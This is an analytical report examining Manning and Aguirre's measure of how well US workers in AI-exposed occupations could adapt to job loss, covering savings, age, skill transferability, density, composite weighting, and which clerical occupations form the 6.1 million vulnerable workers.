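The result on pay also complicates the savings measure. People who earn more than their colleagues have probably saved more, which helps them get through a period without work. But they may also take the largest pay cuts in their next job, because another employer might not pay extra for skills tied to an old system.

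## Transferable skills and local job markets as measures of adaptability

Savings can support a laid-off secretary while she looks for work, but she still needs to find a nearby employer who wants her skills. Manning and Aguirre use two more measures to estimate how easy that would be. Skill transferability compares her occupation's skills with those of other jobs across the country. Labor market density reflects how many people work in the areas where people in her occupation work.

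### Comparing the skills of two jobs

O\*NET rates how important each of 35 skills and 41 work activities is to an occupation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Manning and Aguirre first convert these ratings to percentiles. Almost every job requires active listening, so a rating of 4 for listening may be ordinary, while a 4 for programming is rare. After the conversion, a score of 80 for any skill means that the skill matters more in this occupation than in the jobs of 80% of US workers.

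They then compare each pair of occupations using cosine similarity, which measures whether two jobs need skills in the same proportions. To calculate it, multiply the two jobs' percentiles for each skill and add up the results. Then divide by the "length" of each job's profile, which is the square root of the sum of its squared percentiles. This table shows three invented jobs with only three skills each:

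| Skill | Office job | Bank job | Factory job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Operating equipment | 20 | 10 | 90 |

For the office and bank jobs, the sum is 80 × 70 + 60 × 80 + 20 × 10 = 10,600. The lengths are about 102 and 107, so the similarity is 10,600 ÷ (102 × 107), or 0.97. The office and factory jobs have a similarity of only 0.53.

The similarity measure compares only the proportions between skills, so a job with percentiles of 40, 30 and 10 would match the office job perfectly, even though every skill matters less in it. The measure is also the same in both directions. An office manager and a junior clerk could have nearly identical profiles, but the manager could probably do the clerk's job immediately, while the clerk might need years to become a manager. The measure also leaves out licenses and degrees, so a paralegal's similarity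 to a lawyer is weak evidence that she could become one.

According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2024) studied Germans who lost their jobs between 1975 and 2010 for reasons unrelated to their performance. People who moved to jobs that demanded more skills caught up within seven years with what they would have earned without the job loss, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never caught up. Manning and Aguirre cite this result, but their similarity measure can't distinguish the two kinds of move.

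### Averaging over the possible new jobs

An occupation's transferability is its average similarity to other jobs. Larger jobs count for more, and so do jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow between 2024 and 2034:

Transferability = sum of [employment × (1 + growth) × similarity] ÷ sum of [employment × (1 + growth)]

Suppose that a worker could move to only three jobs:

| Possible new job | Similarity | Employment | Projected growth | Weight | Weight × similarity |
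|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 million | −10% | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 million | +5% | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 million | +10% | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Total | | | | 3.95 | 2.58 |

Transferability is 2.58 ÷ 3.95, or 0.65. Without the growth projections it would be 0.675. The projections lower it only slightly, even though the most similar job is shrinking and the least similar one is growing, because a 10% change over a decade barely alters a job's weight.

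The formula also doesn't account for whether work is scarce, because it measures only how well a worker's skills fit the jobs that exist. If all three jobs lost half their workers, their weights would fall by half, but transferability would still be 0.675.

Real similarities probably vary less than those in the example. Percentiles are never negative, so two long, unrelated profiles would still have a similarity of about 0.75 if their percentiles ranged evenly from 0 to 100. Averaging over hundreds of jobs narrows the range further. Manning and Aguirre later put the four measures on a common scale, which stretches out these small differences, so a modest error in the O\*NET ratings could move an occupation a long way up or down.

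About 15% of the occupations have no O\*NET skill ratings. Manning and Aguirre estimate the missing ratings with k-nearest neighbors, a method that uses data from the most similar occupations that have ratings. If the method averages several neighbors, it will tend to understate whatever makes an occupation unusual, and so make its skills look more transferable than they are. Leaving out the occupations without ratings would reduce the total from 356 to about 303. That is close to the 300 in the book chapter's abstract, so missing skill data may partly explain why the two versions differ, although Manning and Aguirre don't give a reason there.

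### Evidence that transferable skills help

The most direct evidence Manning and Aguirre cite shows a fairly small benefit from transferable skills. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2016) found that workers lost 1% to 4% less in earnings after displacement for every 10 percentage points of additional skill transferability.

Macaluso (2023), in *Skill Remoteness and Post-Layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, found a larger gap using a similar measure. She calculated each occupation's skill remoteness, which is how far its skills are from those of all the jobs in the same metropolitan area, weighting each job by its share of local employment. She then followed people in a long-running national survey after they were laid off. Over four years, workers whose old occupations were more remote than the local median earned about $10,100 less than those whose occupations were less remote, and their losses were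 17.7% larger. The gap was $491 in the month of the layoff and then settled at around $200 a month.

Most of the long-term gap came from lower wages in the next job, with little difference in hours worked. Skills therefore seem to affect wages, the outcome for which the evidence on savings is weakest. Macaluso's results are less informative about particular clerical jobs because she sorted all work into 22 broad groups, which would put secretaries and payroll clerks together in office and administrative support.

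Her measure is also local, unlike the GovAI and Brookings one. Production jobs share more skills with retail and transportation jobs than with healthcare or engineering jobs. A laid-off production worker therefore has more alternatives in Charlotte, North Carolina, a center for production and transportation, than in San Diego, where the largest employers include hospitals, a university and a chip designer. Manning and Aguirre calculate transferability once for the whole country and measure density separately, so the worker's transferability score is the same in both cities.

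Education would have been a simpler measure, but studies disagree about whether more educated workers fare better after losing their jobs. Braga (2018) found that displacement cut the wages of workers with bachelor's degrees by 20% and those of high school dropouts by 3%, while Athey and colleagues (2024) found smaller losses among more educated workers in Sweden. Part of the explanation may be that educated workers often have specialized skills. Barany and Holzheu (2025) found in French and US data that specialization makes people more productive but less likely to find a job.

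Papanikolaou argues that moving to a less exposed occupation depends on the breadth of a worker's skills. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) supports him with data from the LinkedIn profiles of 2.4 million US workers. It groups 16,753 skills into 12 domains according to which skills people tended to list together. Workers whose skills spanned more domains in 2020–2022 were more likely to move in 2023–2025 to a role with less AI exposure and similar seniority. Specialization was only weakly related to such moves, though specialized workers tended to be in better-paid occupations.

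Carpanelli and colleagues caution that this is an association. People choose what to put on their profiles, and LinkedIn overrepresents highly skilled occupations. The job changes also include voluntary ones, which may be easier than finding work after a layoff. Still, a transferability score can miss breadth. Two occupations could have the same average similarity to other jobs even if one moderately resembles nearly everything and the other closely resembles a few large occupations. Manning and Aguirre tried a version of their score that used skill diversity instead of transferability, and report that their main findings largely held.

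### When the alternatives are exposed to AI too

A possible new job counts fully toward transferability even if AI could do most of its work. In the three-job example, job A best fits the person's skills and contributes more than the other two jobs combined. If AI eliminated job A, the person's transferability would fall from 0.65 to 0.45, even though their skills would be the same.

The growth projections could in principle correct for this, but the correction is tiny. Given the weak link between observed exposure and projected growth in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a job with 50 points more exposure than another would lose about 3% of its weight.

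Manning and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research behind their score concerns local layoffs, after which similar jobs were still available elsewhere. They expect the score to be most informative when someone loses a job but related occupations stay stable. If AI affects a whole cluster of related occupations, they write, the number of jobs left may matter more than workers' characteristics.

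AI exposure is likely to cluster among occupations that rely on the same skills. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) compares O\*NET skill ratings with measured AI use across 744 occupations. Exposure tends to be higher where reading comprehension, writing and active listening are important (correlations of 0.34 to 0.37) and lower where operating equipment is important (−0.46). The first three are office skills, so the alternative jobs most similar to a clerk's are probably exposed as well.

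*How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) examines the moves that people without four-year degrees typically make to earn more. It uses data on wages, skills and past job changes from Opportunity@Work, which promotes the hiring of these workers. Only 51% of the routes from mid-level "Gateway" jobs to better-paid "Destination" jobs were not highly exposed to AI. About a third of workers in the Destination jobs, or 12.9 million people, had highly exposed occupations.

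In one example from Heck and colleagues, receptionists can move into customer service and then into better-paid work as payroll and timekeeping clerks. AI could affect every step of that route, because payroll clerks are a vulnerable occupation in the GovAI and Brookings study and customer service is among the jobs where people already use AI most. But Heck and colleagues looked at routes to higher pay, and someone who has just been laid off may have to take a job that pays the same or less. Some of those jobs, such as childcare, are much less exposed to AI.

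A study from Egypt suggests that requiring a new job to be both low-risk and similar in skills can leave many workers with no suitable job to move to. *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (2026) reports that only 24.4% of workers at high risk of automation had a realistic route to a low-risk job. Those who had one could use 53.5% of their existing skills on average. The percentages depend on the researchers' threshold for a realistic move, and Egypt's job market is very different from that of the United States.

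Moving to another exposed job can be a reasonable choice, because exposure can raise demand for workers as well as reduce it. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* examines displaced Americans with relatively low incomes who went through job training. Training raised the earnings of workers from highly exposed occupations by about $1,470 per quarter. Those who aimed for AI-intensive work also gained, though 29% less than similarly exposed trainees who chose more general training.

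One could adjust the score by multiplying each job's weight by the share of its work that is not exposed to AI. If jobs A, B and C had exposures of 60%, 20% and 10%, transferability would be 0.57 instead of 0.65. This adjustment is too pessimistic because it treats exposed work as lost, but it would show how much an occupation's score depends on other jobs that are also exposed.

Clerks might not fall in the ranking, because the other jobs open to software developers and financial analysts are also exposed to AI. Clerks would rank lower only if their alternatives were more exposed than other workers' alternatives. The adjustment could instead lower the scores of highly exposed professionals, which would weaken the study's main finding that exposed workers tend to be adaptable.

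### Measuring the local job market

The density measure uses employment figures from Lightcast, a company that collects labor market data. The geographic units are Core Based Statistical Areas, each of which consists of a city or town and the surrounding counties linked to it by commuting. For each occupation:

Density = sum over all areas of [share of the occupation's workers in the area × log(all workers in the area ÷ its square miles)]

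For example, if 60% of an occupation's workers are in a city with 1,000 workers per square mile and 40% are in a small town with 10, the average base-10 logarithm is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, or about 158 workers per square mile. An ordinary average would be 604, so using logarithms keeps a few very dense cities from dominating the result.

The formula uses the number of workers in all occupations, so a payroll clerk in a dense city gets the same credit for location as a web designer there, even if local firms have stopped hiring payroll clerks. However, *Determinants of Post-Displacement Reemployment Outcomes and Occupation Changes* (2017) reports strong evidence that displaced workers were more likely to find a job where their old occupation made up a larger share of local employment. The areas also consist of whole counties, so one that includes a lot of desert or farmland can look sparse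 even if most of its jobs are concentrated in a single city.

The choice of data supplier matters less. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilds the score using public employment and land-area figures instead of Lightcast's. In that version, the correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.47, close to the original 0.50.

Manning and Aguirre base the density measure mainly on three studies. One of them, Bleakley and Lin (2012), found that people who lost their jobs when plants closed were 3.3% less likely to switch to a different detailed occupation when density was about 2.7 times higher (one unit on the natural log scale). Staying in the same line of work lets people keep using what they know. The Brookings summary presents this finding more loosely, as evidence that changing jobs costs workers less in dense areas.

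The advantage of being able to stay in the same occupation depends on employers still needing people in it. If one insurance office closes in a large city, its claims clerks can apply to a dozen others. But if those offices have all bought the same AI system, the clerks may have to change occupations anyway.

Moretti and Yi (2024) used administrative records of firm closures and found that displaced workers had better reemployment outcomes in larger labor markets. The benefits were particularly strong for college graduates and people with specialized skills. Office clerks, whose work requires neither a degree nor much specialized training, may therefore benefit less from a dense location than the score implies.

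In Sweden, Athey and colleagues (2024) found that population density was among the most important predictors of how much displaced workers lost in earnings. Workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more, even after the researchers accounted for many characteristics of the workers and their employers. Some of this difference may reflect the health of the local economy rather than density itself. Jacobson and colleagues (1993) found larger losses in US regions with weak job growth, and rural areas often have both weak growth and few jobs.

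Remote work could make local job markets less important, especially for people who work at a computer. A bookkeeper in a small town might apply to employers anywhere in the country. Manning and Aguirre reply that many jobs still have to be done in person, that professional networks are concentrated in particular places, and that many workers can't easily move. Heck and colleagues report that about 73% of Americans live and work in the same county.

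Moving to a remote job is also a risky way to escape AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that people who mostly work from home are more exposed to generative AI than others. The bookkeeper would have more openings to choose from, but she would be competing with applicants from across the country for work that AI may also be able to do.

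## How the four measures become one score

Savings, age, skill transferability and labor market density are in different units, from dollars to workers per square mile, so Manning and Aguirre can't simply add them together. They turn the four measures into one score in five steps, drawing on a 2008 OECD and European Commission handbook on composite indicators, which are scores that combine several measures.

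### The five steps

The researchers first limit extreme values so that a few unusual occupations can't stretch the whole scale. For each measure, they find the values at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the workforce and move anything beyond them to those limits. For example, if the 99th percentile for the share of workers aged 55 or over is 48%, an occupation with a share of 60% counts as 48%.

Next they convert each value to a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average. If the average share of workers over 55 is 24% and the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, an occupation with 32% has a Z-score of +1, and one with 20% has a Z-score of −0.5. Every measure then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever its original units.

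A high Z-score is good for savings, transferability and density but bad for age, so they reverse the sign for age. The occupation with 32% of its workers over 55 goes from +1 to −1. They then average the four Z-scores with equal weight, as in this invented occupation:

| Measure | Z-score |
|---|---|
| Savings | +1.0 |
| Skill transferability | +0.2 |
| Labor market density | +0.5 |
| Age (reversed) | −0.8 |
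| Average | +0.225 |

Finally, they rank the occupations by average and find each one's percentile by counting workers rather than occupations. If the averages followed a bell curve with the spread that the paper's published correlations imply, the invented occupation would score about 66 out of 100.

Averaging lets a strength in one measure make up for a weakness in another. An occupation with Z-scores of 0.225 on all four measures would also score 66, although its workers would be less well off and younger. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) note in *Ratings and rankings* that critics object to this feature of weighted averages in general. For displaced workers, this offsetting is only sometimes reasonable. Savings can pay for a long job search in a small town, but someone with no savings who can't find work for three months still can't pay the rent, even in a large city with many employers.

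### What a score of 14 means

Secretaries have an adaptive capacity score of 14, which means that about 14% of US workers are in occupations with a lower average. The score only ranks occupations, so a score of 28 does not mean that workers are twice as adaptable as secretaries. Manning and Aguirre do not estimate a laid-off worker's chance of finding a job, how long the search would take or how much pay the worker would lose.

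The study explains the score as the percentage of US workers who have less adaptive capacity than the average worker in an occupation. That is slightly too strong, because the study ranks occupations by their averages and has no scores for individuals. Many secretaries have more savings than many software developers, so the typical secretary could easily rank above the 14th percentile of individual workers.

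Equal gaps between scores can also correspond to very different gaps between occupations' average Z-scores. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising an occupation's average Z-score from 0 to 0.1 would lift its score from 50 to 57, because so many workers are in occupations near the middle. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 would add less than one point. Two mid-ranking occupations that score five points apart may therefore differ very little, while occupations that score 99 or 100 can differ widely from one another.

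On the same assumption, an occupation falls into the bottom quarter if its average Z-score is below about −0.37, so its workers could be only moderately worse off than average on each measure. The study has no separate standard for how much savings or how many job options a person needs.

Because the score is relative, it is also poorly suited to tracking changes over time. The European Commission's handbook warns that ranking discards information about levels. If workers' savings doubled in every occupation, the scores would hardly change, although nearly everyone could afford to look for work longer.

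### Exposed occupations tend to score higher

The study's central result is that AI exposure and adaptive capacity have a correlation of 0.502 across the 356 occupations, with larger occupations counting for more. A correlation of 0 would mean exposure did not help predict an occupation's adaptive capacity, and 1 would mean the two rose together in a straight line.

A correlation of about 0.5 between exposure and adaptive capacity leaves plenty of exceptions. A straight-line relationship between them accounts for only about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in either one. If they were unrelated, about 25% of highly exposed workers would be in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The actual figure is 16%, or 6.1 million out of 37.1 million. About 71% are in the top half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

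Occupational averages hide differences among people who do the same job, so the correlation between an individual's exposure to AI and ability to cope with job loss is probably weaker than 0.5.

### Savings and density produce most of the correlation

Manning and Aguirre publish the correlation between exposure and each of the four measures:

| Measure | Correlation with AI exposure | Effect on the score |
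|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.591 | Raises it |
| Labor market density | 0.426 | Raises it |
| Skill transferability | 0.227 | Raises it |
| Share of workers aged 55 or over | 0.152 | Lowers it |

Highly exposed occupations tend to have more savings, denser job markets and somewhat more transferable skills. They also have slightly older workers, which lowers their score.

These figures and the correlations among the four measures are enough to work out where the 0.502 comes from. The results below are newly calculated from the published table and apply to the average Z-score before the final ranking step.

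The correlation between exposure and the average of several Z-scores is a fraction. The top is the sum of each measure's correlation with exposure, with a minus sign for age:

0.591 + 0.426 + 0.227 − 0.152 = 1.092

The bottom is the standard deviation of the sum of the four Z-scores. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give the formula for its square, the variance: the number of measures plus twice the sum of the correlations between each pair. Savings have a correlation of 0.360 with transferability and 0.355 with density, and transferability and density have a correlation of 0.126. The share of older workers has correlations of 0.253 with savings, 0.092 with transferability and 0.108 with density, all of which become negative when age is reversed. The six add up to 0.388, so:

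Variance = 4 + 2 × 0.388 = 4.776

Correlation = 1.092 ÷ √4.776 = 1.092 ÷ 2.185 = 0.50

That matches the published 0.502, so the final ranking makes almost no difference to the result. Repeating the calculation with one or two measures removed shows how much each contributes:

| Measures in the average | Sum of correlations with exposure | Variance | Correlation of the average with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
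| All four | 1.092 | 4.776 | 0.50 |
| Without age | 1.244 | 4.682 | 0.57 |
| Without transferability | 0.865 | 2.988 | 0.50 |
| Without density | 0.666 | 3.030 | 0.38 |
| Without savings | 0.501 | 2.852 | 0.30 |
| Without savings and density | 0.075 | 1.816 | 0.06 |

Removing transferability from the score leaves its correlation with exposure unchanged. Transferability has a weak positive link with exposure, which adds to the top of the fraction, but it also varies in ways unrelated to exposure, which adds to the bottom, and the two effects cancel out. Removing savings cuts the correlation by two-fifths. An average of only transferability and age would have almost no relationship with exposure.

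The central result is therefore mostly that people in highly exposed jobs tend to have more savings and work in denser areas. There is much weaker evidence that they could more easily take their skills elsewhere. The Brookings summary gives a different impression by describing highly exposed professionals as having strong pay, diverse skills and deep professional networks as well as financial buffers. The score does not include pay or networks, and leaving out skills would not change the correlation.

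The correlation of 0.502 between exposure and adaptability was also partly predictable, because savings play a large part in the adaptability measure and exposure is highest in better-paid occupations, where people can usually save more. Savings do more to help workers pay for a job search than to raise their next wage. The correlation is therefore good evidence that many exposed workers could afford some time without a job, but weaker evidence that they would find an equally good one.

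The savings figures come from small survey samples, which add random error. Such error usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation between savings and exposure could be stronger than 0.591.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect of adjusting transferability for how exposed the possible new jobs are. If the adjusted measure had no correlation with exposure, and its correlations with the other three measures stayed the same, the correlation between exposure and the overall score would fall from 0.50 to about 0.40, so exposed workers would still tend to score higher.

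### Equal weights do not give equal influence

Manning and Aguirre weight savings, age, skills and location equally because this is simple and transparent. They say they are agnostic about how much each contributes, and nothing in the research on displaced workers suggests that the four matter equally. Anyone can see how they reached a score and recalculate it with different weights.

In his comment on the earlier draft, Papanikolaou argued that the weights should ideally reflect how much each factor protects people against displacement, and suggested basing them on existing studies of displaced workers. The European Commission's handbook also criticizes equal weights, saying they can disguise the lack of an empirical basis. It adds that equal weighting is still a choice, and calls all weights "essentially value judgements".

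Equal weights don't give the four measures equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who rates professors on publications, teaching, and administrative work. She puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them equally. Professors who do well in teaching also tend to do well in administration, with a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to either. As a result, teaching on its own accounts for 66% of the variation in the final ratings and publications for only 23%, about a third as much.

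Age has a quarter of the weight in the adaptive capacity score but little effect on which occupations rank high or low. The other three measures tend to rise together, whereas reversed age moves slightly against all of them. Based on the published correlations, and taken one at a time, savings account for about 45% of the variation in the average Z-score, transferability for 41%, density for 39% and age for only 6%. (The percentages overlap, so they don't add up to 100.)

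To fix this, Beauducel and Kock propose choosing weights that make every measure equally correlated with the final score. Applied to the four measures, their formula gives about 37% of the weight to age and 20% to 22% to each of the others. The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity then falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

The four measures should not necessarily have equal influence on the score, because a measure that matters little after a layoff deserves little influence. The evidence suggests that age matters a lot.

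### Weights from data

A common statistical method for setting the weights is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combination of measures that captures as much of their shared variation as possible. Measures that move together get larger weights than measures that move separately. Manning and Aguirre tried PCA as an alternative and report that their main findings largely held.

PCA does not solve Papanikolaou's problem, because two measures can move together without either helping a displaced worker. For example, occupations with older workers also tend to score higher on savings, job market density and skill transferability. The combination that best captures the shared variation would therefore count an older workforce as an advantage, but research on layoffs shows the opposite. Anyone using PCA this way would have to override it for age. Paruolo and colleagues add that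 PCA weights are hard to interpret and explain, and that the makers of one well-known index of market regulation replaced them with something simpler.

Manning and Aguirre mention another option, the Delphi technique, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise their own. That would at least make the judgments explicit, though the experts would be relying on the same incomplete research.

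The most convincing weights would come from records of what happened to people after they lost their jobs. The Swedish research that supports the density measure comes closest to this. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, followed about 180,000 workers who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed, and compared them with similar workers whose workplaces survived. They used a generalized random forest, which repeatedly splits workers into groups by the characteristic that best separates large earnings losses from small ones.

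Age and years of schooling differed most between the workers with the largest predicted losses and those with the smallest, and routine work was also important. If the same is true in the United States, age should have far more influence on the score than it does now, and the score omits two strong predictors, schooling and routine work. Manning and Aguirre did test a version that included routine work.

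However, the Swedish results can't supply a full set of weights. Athey and colleagues did not include savings, the measure that contributes most to the 0.502, among their worker characteristics. They also predicted lost earnings, whereas savings are included in the score mainly for another reason. Sweden's unemployment benefits and job market also differ from America's. According to the Brookings summary, more US data on the relative importance of each factor would make any measure of adaptive capacity more useful.

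Fixed weights also cannot represent how the factors interact. Athey and colleagues found that local and industry conditions mattered much more for workers whose own characteristics already predicted large losses. Young, well-educated people did fairly well almost anywhere. But in the adaptive capacity score, one extra standard deviation of density adds the same amount to every occupation's average, whether its workers are 25-year-old analysts or 60-year-old clerks.

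Different weights would change the strength of the central result more easily than its direction. Doubling the weight on age would lower the correlation with exposure to about 0.36, but age would need more than eight times the weight of each other measure to bring it to zero. This is because savings, density and transferability all rise with exposure, so any reasonable mixture of them will too. That helps explain why Manning and Aguirre found a positive correlation in every alternative they describe, including versions that treat density differently. Those results support the direction of the relationship, but a version without savings would have been a harder test.

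### Rebuilding the score with public data

*An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability*, published with its code in June 2026, rebuilds the score from public data. The rebuilt version covers 388 occupations and 95.6% of the workforce, which is slightly more occupations but a slightly smaller share of workers than the original. The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.474 in the rebuilt version and 0.502 in the original.

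The replication shows that other people can rebuild the score from Manning and Aguirre's description and get nearly the same central result, which makes a serious coding error in the original less likely. It also shows that the result does not depend on Lightcast's commercial data. This check is useful because removing density altogether would lower the correlation to about 0.38.

But the project uses the same four measures and basic design, so it would repeat any mistake in that design, such as giving savings too much influence or age too little. The similar correlations also don't show whether workers in high-scoring occupations recover better after a layoff. Testing that would require following displaced workers and comparing their outcomes with their occupations' scores.

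A similar correlation also doesn't guarantee a similar number of vulnerable workers. In the book chapter by Manning and Aguirre, 69% of highly exposed workers (23.9 million of 34.7 million) are in the top half for adaptive capacity, close to the 71% in the working paper. But only 10% are in the bottom quarter, compared with 16% in the working paper. The count can change abruptly when a large occupation moves a few places across the cutoff. Office clerks, for example, score 22 in the working paper, just below the cutoff of 25. If different data or weights raised their score by four points, 2.5 million people would leave the vulnerable group, with hardly any effect on the correlation.

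## Which occupations fall into which group

About 37.1 million Americans work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Manning and Aguirre place 26.5 million of them above the median for adaptive capacity and 6.1 million in the bottom quarter, leaving about 4.5 million in between. The table compares those counts with two benchmarks. One assumes that exposure and adaptive capacity are unrelated, and the other assumes a smooth bell-curve relationship with a correlation of 0.5, about what the study found.

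| Adaptive capacity | Highly exposed workers | If unrelated | If smoothly related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 26.5 million | 18.6 million | 28 million |
| Between the bottom quarter and the median | 4.5 million | 9.3 million | 6 million |
| Bottom quarter | 6.1 million | 9.3 million | 3 million |

*The last two columns are calculated from the study's totals and its published correlation.*

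The bottom quarter has about twice as many people as the overall trend would predict, and the group just above it has fewer. Manning and Aguirre describe this pattern as a split between professional and clerical jobs.

Professional and managerial occupations, with 56.9 million workers, average 73 for adaptive capacity and 40% for exposure, which is below the study's 46% cutoff for high exposure. Administrative support, with 17.8 million workers, averages 36 for adaptive capacity and 52.5% for exposure, which is above the cutoff. Manning and Aguirre add that sales, with 13.1 million workers, also combines limited adaptive capacity with substantial exposure.

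About 36 million people are in the bottom quarter of the workforce by adaptive capacity, and roughly 30 million of them work in occupations below the cutoff for high AI exposure. The group with low exposure and high adaptive capacity consists mainly of skilled manual and technical workers, such as electricians, firefighters and health technicians.

### Secretaries and web designers

Web and digital interface designers are more exposed to AI than secretaries (68% versus 59%), but they have a much higher adaptive capacity score (100 versus 14).

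Manning and Aguirre combine the two numbers in a vulnerability score, which they use to shade the dots in their chart. Both inputs are on a scale from 0 to 1:

Vulnerability = √((1 − adaptive capacity) × exposure)

For secretaries, this is √(0.86 × 0.59), or about 0.71. For web designers, it is √(0 × 0.68), or 0.

Web designers' zero means only that no other occupation has workers who are, on average, clearly better placed to cope. The formula multiplies its two parts, so any occupation at the very top for adaptive capacity gets a zero, and web designers would get one even if AI could do everything they do.

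Here is the same calculation for some other highly exposed occupations:

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 | 0 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 | 0.07 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 | 0.07 |
| Chemists and materials scientists | 46% | 96 | 92,000 | 0.14 |
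| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million | 0.62 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 | 0.69 |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 | 0.72 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 | 0.76 |

The study counts an occupation as vulnerable if it meets two cutoffs, one for high exposure to AI and one for low adaptive capacity, regardless of its vulnerability score. Interpreters and translators are extremely exposed and have the highest vulnerability score of the 15 least adaptable occupations in the highly exposed group, but they aren't counted because their adaptive capacity is a few points too high. Office clerks have the second-lowest vulnerability score of the 15, but all 2.5 million of them are counted because they narrowly meet both cutoffs.

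Unlike the vulnerability score, the cutoffs make it possible to count people. The score keeps information that the cutoffs discard, but it multiplies a share of tasks by a rank, which are different kinds of quantity. The worst-placed occupation is different under each method.

Web designers are an extreme example of an adaptable occupation, and there are only 111,000 of them, compared with 1.7 million secretaries. The 15 highly exposed occupations with the highest scores, all 96 or more, employ about 3.1 million people, or 12% of the 26.5 million workers in the adaptable group. Most of the group's other occupations have lower scores, which go down to the median. An occupation with a score of 51 counts as adaptable even though its workers are about as well placed to adapt as the typical American worker.

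Manning and Aguirre note that accountants and computer programmers, like financial advisors, rank only moderately in ability to adapt among highly exposed occupations. Programmers also came first in Anthropic's ranking by observed exposure. The Philadelphia Inquirer article's claim that most web designers "will be fine" is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the technology industry.

### The ten vulnerable occupations

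The 6.1 million vulnerable workers are in just ten occupations. All ten are in Manning and Aguirre's table of the least adaptable exposed occupations, and their employment adds up to the published total:

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks, general | 50% | 22 | 2,500,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14 | 1,700,000 |
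| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24 | 469,000 |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| Eligibility interviewers, government programs | 59% | 18 | 156,000 |
| Property appraisers and assessors | 50% | 15 | 59,000 |
| Tax examiners, collectors and revenue agents | 62% | 18 | 54,000 |
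| Door-to-door sales workers, news and street vendors | 50% | 3 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | | | **6,101,000** |

Office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries account for about five million of the 6.1 million workers, or 82%. Door-to-door sellers and street vendors have the lowest adaptive capacity in the table, but there are too few of them to affect the rounded total.

The federal job classification puts six of the ten occupations in administrative support: the three largest, plus court clerks, payroll clerks and eligibility interviewers, who decide whether people qualify for public benefits. Those six employ about 5.5 million people. The other four employ about 600,000, mostly insurance agents, with some appraisers and tax officials. "Clerical" is therefore a fair description of the group as a whole, though not of every occupation in it.

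Most clerical workers, however, are not in the vulnerable group. Administrative support employs 17.8 million people, of whom 12.3 million are in occupations that miss at least one of the two cutoffs. If Manning and Aguirre weighted their group averages by employment, as they did their correlations and percentiles, the average score is about 19 for the six vulnerable clerical occupations and about 44 for the rest of administrative support. Office workers in the second group are only slightly worse placed than the typical American worker.

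Only some secretaries are in the count. General secretaries, who have an adaptability score of 14, and medical secretaries, who score 23, are included. Legal secretaries are more exposed than either, at 75%, but their score of 37 excludes them. Executive secretaries are not among the 15 least adaptable occupations.

Two occupations can also get the same score for different reasons. Payroll clerks and property appraisers both have an exposure of 50% and an adaptive capacity of 15, but we can't tell from the combined score whether low savings, an older workforce or something else explains each occupation's result. One group might need cash after a layoff, while the other might need help finding employers who will hire people in their late fifties.

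The employment figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, which leaves out self-employed people. The tables therefore undercount interpreters, tax preparers and street vendors, many of whom work for themselves. The omission has little effect on the figures for office clerks.

### How far the total depends on the cutoffs

Receptionists and information clerks have an exposure of 58% and an adaptive capacity score of 30, which puts them just outside the vulnerable group. There are 965,000 of them, more than there are medical secretaries.

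In the Brookings summary, Manning and colleagues name office clerks, secretaries, receptionists and medical secretaries as some of the largest occupations in their list of exposed jobs with low adaptive capacity, but the study's own rule excludes receptionists. The four occupations happen to employ about six million people, about one in six of them receptionists, so a reader could easily mistake them for the 6.1 million.

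The total changes a good deal when the cutoffs move:

| Rule | Occupations | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive capacity of 20 or less | 7 | 2.3 million |
| Exposure of 51% or more, adaptive capacity below 25 | 6 | 3.4 million |
| The study's rule, without office clerks | 9 | 3.6 million |
| The study's rule | 10 | 6.1 million |
| Adaptive capacity of 30 or less | 14 | 7.4 million |

*Calculated from Manning and Aguirre's published scores, which are rounded to whole numbers. Except in the second row, the exposure cutoff is 46%.*

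Raising the adaptive capacity cutoff by five points adds 1.3 million people to the vulnerable group, most of them receptionists. Lowering it by five points removes 3.8 million, because office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents all score between 22 and 24. More than 60% of the people in the group are within three points of leaving it.

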